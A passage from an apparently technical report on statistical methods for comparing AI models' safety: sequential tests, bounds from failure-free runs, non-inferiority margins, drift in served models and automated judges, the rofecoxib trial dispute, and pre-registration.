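The test keeps a running score, which starts at 1. Each failure multiplies the score by a factor that depends on which model failed:

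new model fails: θ(n₀ + n₁) / (n₀ + θn₁)

baseline fails: (n₀ + n₁) / (n₀ + θn₁)

Here θ is the hazard ratio that the evaluators want to detect, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of conversations at risk for the baseline and the new model. If θ = 2 and n₀ = n₁, a failure by the new model multiplies the score by 4/3 and a failure by the baseline multiplies it by 2/3. When the models are equally safe, the next failure is equally likely to come from either one, so the average factor is 1. The chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so evaluators can reject equal safety as soon as it does.

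If the new model's hazard is twice the baseline's, the score takes roughly 55 failures on average to reach 20. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level needs 72 failures for 90% power. But the score sometimes takes much longer, so evaluators who want to guarantee a given power must plan for a larger sample than the ordinary test needs. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which the test has less power at any fixed analysis but evaluators can keep collecting data beyond the planned maximum. Ter Schure and colleagues also show that the scores from separate trials can be multiplied together, so two laboratories testing the same pair of models could combine their evidence even if one started because of the other's result.

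The guarantee covers only false alarms. Suppose evaluators analyse the ten-turn example one turn at a time. A score with θ = 2, designed to detect a less safe new model, falls so far in the early turns that it ends at about 0.01, even though the new model has 62 more failures. A score with θ = 0.5, designed to detect a safer new model, passes 20 on the first turn. Evaluators who stopped there would have valid evidence that the hazards differ, but no evidence about the remaining nine turns.

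The evaluators may use a different θ for each turn if they choose it before seeing that turn's failures. Setting θ to 1 for the first five turns leaves the score unchanged, and setting it to 2 afterwards takes the score past 20 on turn 6. This works well here because the guess about timing is right. A wrong guess would reduce power but would not raise the false-alarm rate.

### What a result with no failures supports

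If n independent conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or about 3/n. For 300 conversations the bound is 1%, because a model that fails in 1% of conversations has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure.

The bound applies only up to the horizon. If the 300 conversations had five turns each, they would put no upper bound on the failure rate by turn 10. Extrapolating from the early turns can badly underestimate that rate. In the ten-turn example, if the new model's hazard stayed at its level from the first five turns, the failure rate after ten turns would be 4.9%, but the actual rate is 24.5%. The evidence is also weaker when conversations end early. If only 40 of the 300 conversations reach turn 10, the upper bound on the hazard at that turn is 7.2%.

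Repeating prompts also raises the upper bound on the failure rate. If 1,000 independent conversations produced no failures, the bound would be 0.3%, but it is roughly 2% if the conversations came from 50 prompts used 20 times each, with a correlation of 0.3 between conversations that share a prompt. Kaur recommends modeling the correlation statistically rather than just putting the effective sample size into the formula. Either method needs an estimate of the correlation from a pilot or another AI model, because how failures cluster cannot be estimated from data with no failures.

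Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. The calculation takes the ratio of the chances of a clean result under two possible harm rates, p and half of p. If p is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If p is 0.1%, it favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. The table gives Kaur's figures for rarer harms.

| Harm rate p | Chance that a model with this rate has no failures in 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
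|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 |

Kaur uses these results to reject the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is stronger evidence than a single failure when the harm's rate is around 1%, but weaker when the rate is below about 0.13%. For the rarest harms, no benchmark of realistic size can provide much reassurance, so developers would need other kinds of evidence.

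These numbers assume a comparison between harm rates of p and half of p. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from 0.1% would take about 255 clean prompts instead of 458. A clean result is informative only if an unsafe model would probably have failed the test, so Kaur wants evaluators to try their tests on a model known to be unsafe. This seems especially useful for late harms. If a model starts to misbehave on turn 6, a five-turn test produces the same result for that model as for a safe one, and adding prompts does not help. Evaluators could build a model that fails only on late turns and check that their test detects it.

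### Showing that the new model is not much worse

A non-significant difference is not evidence that two models are equally safe, as the log-rank result after eight turns of the ten-turn example showed. A non-inferiority test is more useful. The evaluators choose a margin, which is the most extra harm they would accept from the new model. They conclude that the new model is not unacceptably worse only if the whole confidence interval for the extra harm lies below the margin. The table applies a margin of 2 percentage points to the failure rates in the ten-turn example, with 1,000 conversations per model.

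| Horizon | New model's excess failures, in points | 95% interval | Result with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 5 | −7.1 | −9.2 to −5.1 | Passes |
| Turn 7 | −1.2 | −4.1 to 1.7 | Passes |
| Turn 8 | 1.5 | −1.7 to 4.6 | Inconclusive |
| Turn 9 | 3.9 | 0.5 to 7.3 | Worse than the baseline, but possibly within the margin |
| Turn 10 | 6.2 | 2.7 to 9.8 | Worse by more than the margin |

The same model passes easily at turn 5 and fails clearly at turn 10. Evaluators can guard against the choice of a horizon that favors the new model by requiring it to pass at several turns. They don't need to correct for multiple tests, because the model must pass every one. However, a truly safe model is less likely to pass all the tests than to pass a single one.

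Small evaluations often fail to establish non-inferiority even for a model that is as safe as the baseline. If both models had the baseline's 18.3% failure rate, a test with 1,000 conversations per model would establish non-inferiority only about 21% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take about 7,900 conversations per model. A wider margin would require fewer conversations, but evaluators would have to accept more harm.

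An equivalence test also rules out a large difference in the other direction. The usual method, two one-sided tests, concludes that the models are equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% interval lies entirely between minus and plus the margin. At turn 7 that interval runs from −3.6 to 1.2 points, so the test does not show equivalence within a 2-point margin, because the new model could be 3.6 points safer. Non-inferiority is usually enough for a safety decision. Equivalence matters more when a developer claims that a change, such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, has no effect on safety.

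In its guidance, the FDA asks for a similar approach to deaths in cancer trials. Some drugs shrink tumours but shorten patients' lives through side effects, so the FDA wants every randomised cancer trial to assess survival as a safety measure, even when survival is not the main outcome. It advises developers to choose a threshold for harm in advance and plan to observe enough deaths to rule out harm above it. If long survival makes precise estimates impossible, they can use a less strict rule, such as a 90% interval instead of a 95% one.

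The FDA generally recommends the Cox hazard ratio and the log-rank test for the main analysis. When developers expect non-proportional hazards, they should also plan supplementary measures such as survival at fixed times and restricted mean survival. For an AI model whose risk relative to another model reverses over time, the main measure should probably be the failure rate at a fixed horizon, with the hazard ratio and log-rank test as supplements. Ruling out a hazard ratio of 1.3 with 90% power would take about 611 events if the true ratio were 1, and the estimated ratio would still be an average that could hide a dangerous late period.

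The guidance is not yet final or binding. The FDA published it as a draft in August 2025, and its *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* still listed it as a draft in July 2026.

### How much power is enough when people take part?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose stricter standards for studies of harmful capability. These studies measure how much better people perform a harmful task, or a safe substitute for it, with an AI model than with ordinary tools such as web search. The researchers argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and equivalence tests when a result is not significant.

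Raising the power from 90% to 95% only increases the number of events needed to detect a doubled hazard from 88 to 109. The choice of the smallest effect that would be worrying matters much more. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement in performance as an example. If 2% of people can complete a task without AI, a study would need about 220 people per group to detect a rise to 10% with 95% power. The same study would detect a rise to 6% less than 60% of the time, although tripling the number of people who can do something dangerous could also be serious.

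Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest varying how often participants use the model, because people may learn to get more out of it. If the benefit grows with practice, the study needs 95% power to detect it at the end of the practice period. A one-session study of any size could miss that benefit.

### Lower bounds for individual prompts

An overall failure rate does not show which prompts are risky. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) estimates a lower bound on the number of attempts until a model's first unsafe answer to a given prompt. If a prompt has a constant 1% chance of an unsafe answer on each attempt, the first one comes on attempt 11 or later about 90% of the time, so 11 would be a correct 90% lower bound.

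The researchers sample many answers to a set of training prompts and teach a predictor to estimate the bound from the prompt's text. They then sample answers to a separate set of calibration prompts, check how often failures come before the predicted bound, and adjust the bounds until about 90% of them hold. The budget is too small to sample every calibration prompt, so those that are sampled count for more. The number of attempts for each prompt must not depend on the answers seen along the way, because that would bias the calibration.

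Davidov and colleagues tested this on 99,442 sentence openings, using a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to complete them. An automated classifier labeled which of the roughly 30 million completions were toxic. The proposed method came close to the intended 90% at every budget tested. Uncalibrated predictions were too cautious, and a simpler way of allocating the samples gave unreliable bounds at small budgets.

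The guarantee does not require attempts on the same prompt to be independent, so in principle it also covers a risk that changes from one attempt to the next. But it holds only on average over prompts like those in the calibration set. Among the prompts with the highest bounds, which look safest, more than 10% could fail before their bound. The guarantee also no longer holds if users send different kinds of prompts, and it covers failures as the classifier labels them, including any it labels wrongly.

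These bounds are better suited to deciding how many times a user may retry a prompt than to comparing two models. A bound of 1 is always correct, since no failure can come before the first attempt. A smaller bound for one model may therefore mean only that its predictor is less accurate. To compare the models, evaluators would need to run both on the same prompts and count the failures.

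## What if the two models were tested at different times?

Evaluators who tested the baseline when it came out may reuse that result instead of retesting it alongside the new model. The comparison then mixes the difference between the models with everything else that changed between the two dates. The provider may have altered the baseline or its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message). The automated judge may be a newer version, attackers may have learned new jailbreaks, and different people may be using the assistant.

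### An invented rollout

Calendar time can also distort a comparison when both models are in use. In this invented example, a provider sends 10% of conversations to the new model in period 1 and 50% in period 2. A jailbreak spreads online between the periods.

| | Baseline: harms | Baseline: rate | New model: harms | New model: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90 in 9,000 | 1.0% | 8 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
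| Period 2 | 150 in 5,000 | 3.0% | 130 in 5,000 | 2.6% |
| Both periods pooled | 240 in 14,000 | 1.7% | 138 in 6,000 | 2.3% |

The new model has the lower rate in each period but the higher rate overall, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. Period 2 was riskier for both models, and 83% of the new model's conversations took place in it, compared with only 36% of the baseline's. A test on the pooled rates gives a Z of +2.6, so an evaluator would conclude that the new model is significantly more harmful.

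A stratified estimate compares the models within each period and then averages the differences:

difference = sum over p of w_p × [new model's rate in period p − baseline's rate in period p]

Here w_p is the share of all conversations that fall in period p, which is one half for each period. The result is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +0.1. These data do not show that the new model is safer, but they would satisfy a non-inferiority margin of 0.2 points.

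The log-rank test can be stratified in the same way, by calculating expected harms separately for each period and adding up the differences between observed and expected harms. For these counts, the new model has 9.8 expected harms in period 1 and 140 in period 2. The observed harms are 8 and 130, so Z is −1.3.

Stratification assumes that, within each period, the choice of model is unrelated to risk. If the provider gave the new model to paying customers first, each period would still compare different kinds of users. The periods must also be short. If the new model's share of traffic rose during period 2 while the jailbreak was still spreading, the same distortion would occur within that period. Daily strata would remove most of it, and the stratified log-rank test still works when each day has only a few harms.

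Random assignment within each period solves the first problem. If the provider also keeps the split constant, for example by always assigning 30% to one model, both models get the same mix of periods and even their pooled rates can be compared fairly. In an automated test, evaluators can shuffle the runs so that both models answer the same prompts within the same few hours.

Evaluators can adapt the model-by-turn interaction to test whether the difference between the models changed from one period to the next:

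logit(P(harm)) = α_p + β × m + γ × m × q

where m is again 1 for the new model, q is 1 in period 2, and the α_p terms absorb whatever changed for both models. If the change in the gap, γ, is large, the average over both periods describes neither one, and the later period is probably the better guide to future use.

Whether the gap has changed can depend on how evaluators measure it. In the rollout, the new model's advantage doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 points but shrinks from 20% fewer harms to 13% fewer. There are too few data to establish either change. With only eight harms from the new model in period 1, the ratio of the two models' harm rates in that period could be from about 0.4 to 1.6.

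### How stable are served models?

Evaluators can keep testing the same model by pinning its version, which means calling it by an identifier for one fixed release. An alias is a name that the provider can point to newer releases. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked the public documentation of nine providers. All nine offered versioned identifiers, but only five documented identifiers that fix a particular release, and only two published a list of which release each alias stood for. From May 2024, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions. No provider published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety report.

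Those findings concern disclosure, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for actual changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x", asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they flagged a change only when one day's readings differed sharply from the previous day's.

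They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a four-week comparison of two endpoints would have about a 12% chance of including at least one change.

No provider confirmed a change, and the method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. It also doesn't show whether a change affected safety. But at GPT-4.1's prices it costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint, so evaluators could run it throughout a study to flag possible changes to investigate. It requires an endpoint that returns token probabilities. Of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% did.

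Pinning a model does not keep the rest of the product constant. On three occasions in 2025, users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an improperly modified system prompt. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. Attacks also change, so a pinned baseline will face jailbreaks that nobody knew about when evaluators first tested it.

Rerunning the baseline alongside the new model deals with most of these problems, but the old version may no longer be available. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) lost access to one of twelve models partway through the study when its provider classed it as legacy. A later version is a poor substitute because it may refuse more or less often. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. The study's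 harm scale put refusals in its lowest category, so a drop in refusals can change a model's harm score even if its other answers are no more harmful.

### When the judge changes

A new version of the judge can change the results even if every answer stays the same. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini review the same conference submissions. The later version's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower for Claude Opus and 53 lower for Gemini, while rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions as essay graders, and scores shifted in all five, by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

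Neither study judged harms, but safety judges seem similarly sensitive. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) changed only the wording of a judge's instructions and moved the measured harm rate by up to 24.2 points, far more than most differences an evaluator would want to detect.

If evaluators kept the baseline's transcripts, the current judge can score them again. Converting the old scores with a formula would be cheaper, but it works only for some changes in the judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave identical research proposals to old and new versions of three judges. The new Qwen judge was mainly more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation, which a formula can largely correct. If a new version ranks items differently, no formula can recover its scores from the old ones, and evaluators have to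 rescore everything. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, so rescoring with it would be useless. Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 trial calls on a fixed set of items to find out which problem a new judge has.

A judge's errors may not cancel even when it scores both models. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), two judges labelled the same clinical answers. The rate of answers labelled unsafe was 54 percentage points higher with the stricter judge for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only about 5 points higher for Grok 4.3. Switching judges could change which model looks safer. Evaluators need human labels on a sample from each model to know which judge is more accurate. Rescoring also does not update the old attacks or the old model's replies to them.

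During a long study, evaluators can watch for changes in the judge with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already labelled. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge rescore one anchor at regular intervals and tracks the gap between its score and the human label. A change in the model under test cannot affect the anchors, so a shift in that gap suggests that the judge has changed. Evaluators add the evidence to a running score that they can check at any time, as in the safe log-rank test.

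Li tested this by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the method detected the change in all 60 runs. A common alternative, repeating a Z test on the most recent data after every observation, gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. But if the anchors and the main results both raise an alarm at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge, so it could miss a model that became more harmful just as the judge changed. The anchor set also has to be large enough. Sunkavalli detected four of the five version shifts with 20 rescored essays, but detecting the smallest shift would have taken about 100.

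### Should stored baseline results count at all?

Clinical statisticians face this choice in platform trials, where new treatments join over time and share one control group. For a treatment that joins late, concurrent controls are control patients who could have been assigned to it, and non-concurrent controls are those who enrolled before it joined. Including the earlier patients can increase power and reduce the number of new patients needed, according to *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024), but it can bias the result if outcomes change over time. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) warns that simply pooling the two sets of controls can also raise the false-positive rate.

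In the rollout example, adding old baseline data would risk a large bias for a modest gain in precision. Suppose the new model had only entered service in period 2, with 5,000 conversations for each model. If nothing had drifted, adding the baseline's 9,000 conversations from period 1 would shrink the standard error by about 18%, as if each model had about 7,400 conversations in period 2. Even unlimited old conversations could shrink it by only about 29%, because the uncertainty about the new model would remain. But the baseline's harm rate tripled between the periods, so pooling makes the new model look 0.9 points worse, although comparing the models within period 2 shows it 0.4 points better.

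A compromise is a regression that gives each period its own level of risk. This needs a third model that evaluators tested in both periods. The third model's results show how much the risk drifted, so evaluators can adjust the baseline's old result. If every model has the same number of conversations in each period it runs in, and outcomes are equally variable, pooling would reduce the variance of the estimated difference by 25% and the regression by 12.5%. With only two models, the old baseline results add nothing to the regression's estimate of the difference.

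*On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (2021) found that this kind of regression controls the false-positive rate if the drift is the same for every treatment on the regression's scale. That assumption is doubtful for AI models, because a new jailbreak may work on one model but not another. Some Bayesian methods instead give earlier controls less weight the more they differ from the concurrent ones. In the rollout, these methods would make little use of the old data, but they could miss the drift if there were few concurrent conversations.

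A small rerun of the baseline offers limited reassurance because it can reliably detect only large changes in the harm rate. About 430 conversations would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 3% with 90% power. Detecting a rise of 0.4 points, the size of the difference between the models in period 2, would take more than 7,000, and with that many, evaluators might as well use the fresh results as the baseline. The main comparison should therefore use results from testing both models at the same time, with stored results as a secondary analysis.

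### Guidelines for randomised trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. It does not cover tests that only score a model's answers, but its warnings about time apply to them too. It recommends keeping the model version fixed, because an unannounced update partway through a trial would give people in the same group different treatments. It treats changes to the measuring instrument as a separate threat. Researchers should report the exact version, settings and prompts, and check whether their results are sensitive to any change in the system during the study.

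The guidelines also warn against short studies. Measurements taken right after a two-hour session cannot show whether an effect lasts, and a one-hour experiment is too short to show whether people become dependent on the AI. Early gains may also come from the tool's novelty and fade after the study ends.

These two concerns conflict, because a longer study leaves more time for the system to change. At the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues measured, a six-month comparison of two endpoints would have about a 58% chance of including at least one change. Pinning may prevent some of these changes, but many users may have moved to a newer model by the end of a long study, and the result would need to be tested separately on that model.

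Staggered enrolment helps separate the effects of prolonged use from those of an update. If everyone starts on the same day, harm from an update in the sixth week looks like harm from prolonged use.

Following the guidelines' statistical advice makes such studies larger. According to the guidelines, testing an interaction takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect. That figure is right when an evaluator splits a study into two equal periods and wants to detect a change in the difference between models as large as the average difference. The guidelines also recommend p-values below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. This threshold would raise the number of events needed to detect a doubled hazard with 90% power from 88 to 140.

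The stricter threshold protects against false claims that AI has an effect, but it makes real harm harder to establish with a given sample. This fits poorly with Vaccaro and colleagues' view that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The guidelines are also new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

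## What should be fixed before the data are seen?

In the invented ten-turn example, the new model is safer than the baseline for the first five turns and more dangerous for the next five. Both of these reports could be true: its developer could choose a five-turn horizon and report that it has about a quarter of the baseline's failures, and a competitor could choose ten turns and report that it fails more often. If they choose the horizon after seeing the results, readers can't tell how much of the conclusion comes from the data and how much from the choice.

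Besides the horizon, an analyst can choose the clock, the score below which an answer counts as harmful, the measure, the weights, the test, and the scale on which time enters a regression. Three horizons, two definitions of harm, three measures and two ways of handling unfinished conversations already give 36 possible analyses.

Each extra analysis adds another chance of a false alarm. If two models are equally safe, four independent tests at the 5% level give at least one significant result 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Tests on the same conversations are correlated, which lowers this figure, but it stays above 5%. With the correlation in the ten-turn example, an analyst who ran the early-weighted and late-weighted log-rank tests and reported the stronger result would raise a false alarm about 8% of the time. Running the log-rank test at all ten possible horizons would give at least one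 false alarm about 19% of the time.

The usual protection is pre-registration, a dated public record of the hypotheses and analysis, made before anyone sees the data. Readers can then check whether the analysts changed their method after seeing the results. Pre-registration does not make the choices correct, though. The Women's Health Initiative planned its weights in advance and still guessed wrong about when heart disease would appear.

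### The rofecoxib trial

A disputed claim about Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) depended partly on the time scale used in one statistical test. In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported the heart risks found in APPROVe, a trial of whether three years of the drug would prevent growths in the bowel. The trial randomly assigned 1,287 patients to rofecoxib and 1,299 to a placebo. A committee that did not know which patients had taken the drug confirmed the thrombotic events (harms from blood clots, such as heart attacks and strokes).

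| Period | Rofecoxib: events | Placebo: events | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 | 20 | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 | 6 | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 | 26 | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |

The overall increase was statistically significant (p = 0.008), and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. According to the published abstract, the increased risk "became apparent after 18 months of treatment". In the body of the paper, the researchers described this finding as post hoc, meaning that they had not planned the analysis, but they left that label out of the abstract.

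The researchers supported the 18-month claim with a test for proportional hazards, which gave p = 0.01. Such a test fits

ln HR(t) = β + γ × g(t)

and checks whether γ is zero. According to the paper's methods section, g(t) was the logarithm of time, but the analysts had actually used time itself. In the journal's correction, which Errors and Omissions' *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006) quotes, the logarithm gave p = 0.07. The editors removed the 18-month statements from the abstract.

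The two scales give different results because they are sensitive to different patterns of change. Between month 1 and month 36, the midpoint is about month 18 on a linear scale and month 6 on a logarithmic one. A difference that grows mostly in the later months fits a straight line in time better than one in log time. Neither scale is wrong, but an analyst who chooses between them after seeing the curves can choose the one that gives the preferred p-value.

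Merck and the journal disagreed about what the error was. Merck (2006) said it was correcting its "prior description" of a statistical method and that the results had not changed. The journal kept the description and replaced the p-value. After the correction, CNNMoney's *Medical journal publishes Vioxx correction* (2006) reported that Merck still claimed that the risk rose only after 18 months. The company faced more than 10,000 lawsuits, and its lawyers had relied on that claim.

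Steven Nissen, a cardiologist and critic of the study, told CBS News that the authors had now "removed any claim that there was a delay in risk" (*Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw*). The journal's statistical consultant, quoted in Physician's First Watch (2006), concluded that the data did not show that a shorter course was safe.

The consultant's conclusion seems right, and it would have been right even with p = 0.01, because a changing hazard ratio does not mean that the early ratio is 1. The interval for the first 18 months runs up to 2.15, so it includes a doubling of the risk. With only 42 events in that period, a log-rank test would have had about 56% power to detect the relative risk of 1.92 found over the whole trial. Nor does p = 0.07 show that the risk was present from the start, although CBS News described the correction that way. Comparing the two periods in the table gives a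 p-value of about 0.016, but this overstates the evidence for a delay because the researchers chose the 18-month split after looking at the curves.

The choice of which events to count may have mattered more than the time scale. The 2005 analysis counted only events that occurred during treatment or within 14 days afterwards. By the end of the trial, 32% of the rofecoxib group had stopped treatment early, compared with 25% of the placebo group. Of these, 25 patients on rofecoxib and 7 on placebo stopped because of high blood pressure. If these patients were at higher risk of a heart attack, the 14-day rule removed more high-risk people from the rofecoxib group.

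HealthDay (2006) reported that when researchers added events that occurred after treatment, the curves began to separate at four to six months, though there were too few events for statistical significance. Two of the trial's investigators attributed the difference from the 2005 results to the events the 14-day rule had excluded.

The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), tried to follow patients for at least a year after treatment and obtained extended follow-up data for 84% of them. It counted heart attacks, strokes and certain deaths together, and found 59 events on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.79 (95% interval 1.17 to 2.73) and did not change substantially over time. The researchers considered the data compatible with an early increase in risk that lasted for a year after treatment. According to NEJM Clinician, an independent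 group carried out this follow-up with funding from Merck.

This evidence favours the critics on timing, although being "compatible with" an early increase does not prove there was one. To prevent the dispute, the plan would have had to fix both the time scale and how long to count events after a patient stopped the drug. An AI study over weeks of use needs the same two decisions, because an assistant may still affect people after they stop using it.

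### Testing the assumption first

In some plans, analysts use the data to choose the main test. They first test whether the hazards are proportional. If the result is not significant, they use the log-rank test, and otherwise an alternative such as a late-weighted test. Brugger, Friede and colleagues (2024), in *A two-step testing approach for comparing time-to-event data under non-proportional hazards*, found that this can substantially raise the false-alarm rate, even if both tests are valid on their own.

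The cause is that the preliminary test and the alternative respond to the same chance patterns. Suppose two equally safe models have a 2% hazard on each of ten turns. In large samples, the late-weighted statistic is then approximately

Z_late = 0.84 × Z_log-rank + 0.54 × Z_pre

where Z_pre comes from a preliminary test for a steady change over turns. If Z_pre happens to be 2.5, the analyst switches to the late-weighted test, which then gives a significant result about 24% of the time instead of 5%.

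The overall false-alarm rate depends on what the analyst does after switching. The table gives approximate rates for this example when the final test is two-sided at the 5% level. In the last row, the preliminary test compares the two halves of the conversation.

| Analysis if hazards do not look proportional | Preliminary test at 5% | Preliminary test at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Late-weighted (0, 1) test | 5.8% | 6.5% |
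| Joint test of an effect and its change | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| Separate tests of turns 1–5 and 6–10, reporting the stronger | 8.0% | 10.8% |

The last row is close to what people do informally when they notice that two curves separate late and then test the late part.

Brugger and colleagues correct the error rate with a permutation test. They randomly shuffle the group labels many times and repeat the entire two-step procedure on each shuffled data set. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles that give a smaller p-value than the real data. In an AI evaluation where both models receive the same prompts, the shuffle should randomly swap the two models' results within each prompt, because shuffling across prompts would ignore the pairing.

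Even with the error rate corrected, the choice of test can depend on the scale used in the preliminary test. If the preliminary test used a 5% level, the rofecoxib data would have led to the log-rank test on the logarithmic scale and to the alternative on the linear scale. In a small evaluation, the preliminary test will also seldom detect non-proportional hazards, so the log-rank test will usually be used, even though the alternative was included to detect differences that the log-rank test misses.

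A two-step plan, which checks for proportional hazards and then chooses a comparison, is acceptable if the analysts fix both steps in advance, including the time scale, and control the error rate of the whole procedure. Both possible comparisons should also address the same question. If the plan compares failure rates in one case and restricted mean times in the other, chance can determine whether delaying a harm counts as a benefit. Evaluators who care about the failure rate at turn 10 can test it directly, without checking for proportional hazards.

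### Pre-registration in AI safety research

Pre-registration is still rare in AI safety evaluation, although Kirk and colleagues pre-registered their companionship trial. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is one of the most detailed examples. It tested whether the safety scores of six models change when the models run inside scaffolds, software that may split a task into parts or call a model several times. It included 60,112 scored evaluations on four safety benchmarks.

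The plan listed 29 choices that an analyst could make in more than one way. Gringras then ran the analysis in 18 versions, covering every combination of options for three of those choices: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat answers that the software could not read. A broader exploratory set of 384 versions varied nine choices. Readers can use such a set to see whether a conclusion depends on one convenient choice. But the versions reuse the same data, so agreement among 384 of them does not count as 384 separate pieces of evidence, and the set covers only the choices that someone thought to vary.

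If Gringras had identified refusals by keywords instead of using an AI judge, that change alone would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

Fixing a margin in advance also settled how to describe a small difference. Two of the three scaffolds lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points on average. Both differences were statistically significant but within the pre-registered equivalence margin of 2 points. Without that margin, an analyst could have presented the same result as evidence of harm or as too small to matter.

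Gringras changed the registered plan after realising that the items meant to test sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not test it. An addendum to the registration introduced a different benchmark, and the original items became a control task with no safety content. The main results prompted a later experiment, which Gringras labelled exploratory for that reason, even though its design was fixed. Mistakes in a plan are much less damaging when researchers disclose them.

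### Registering before the next model exists

Pre-registration works best when the data don't exist yet. In AI research, data often take only minutes to generate, so anyone with access to a model can try an analysis, adjust the prompt and register the version that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on current models, register it with rules for which future models qualify, and run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

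They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models estimated how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the answer should be none. In the second, models judged which of two consecutive days in someone's food diary had fewer calories, and the answer should be the later day half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as successful p-hacking if it produced the desired false result, meaning that the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

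The false result did not carry over to the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. The researchers also registered the experiment itself before the next model came out. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

The diary result probably overstates the protection. Across the 100 pairs of days, a model guessing at random would have about a 31% chance of choosing the later day at least 53 times. Some of the apparent p-hacking may therefore have been chance results that did not recur. The researchers note that statistical significance would require 59%, and they also checked other thresholds. Even on the published figures, more than a quarter of the false results remained.

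The method suits a comparison between a new model and a baseline, since evaluators can settle the scripts, horizon and margin before the new model is released. They could also register rules for choosing a future judge, with a minimum accuracy on human-labelled answers so that they don't have to accept a bad one. But the new model's developer can use it before release and could try several analyses before registering one. Registration by an outside evaluator without early access would be more convincing.

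### When the conclusion changes between versions

A trial of ChatGPT use shows how much readers need to know about the planned analysis. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups for four weeks. Each group used one of three forms of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) for one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

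In the March 2025 version, several differences between the groups were significant. After adjustment for daily use, people who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence than people who used text (p < 0.0001). The voice groups' advantages shrank or disappeared among people who used the chatbot more. The abstract of the updated version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but it does report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition.

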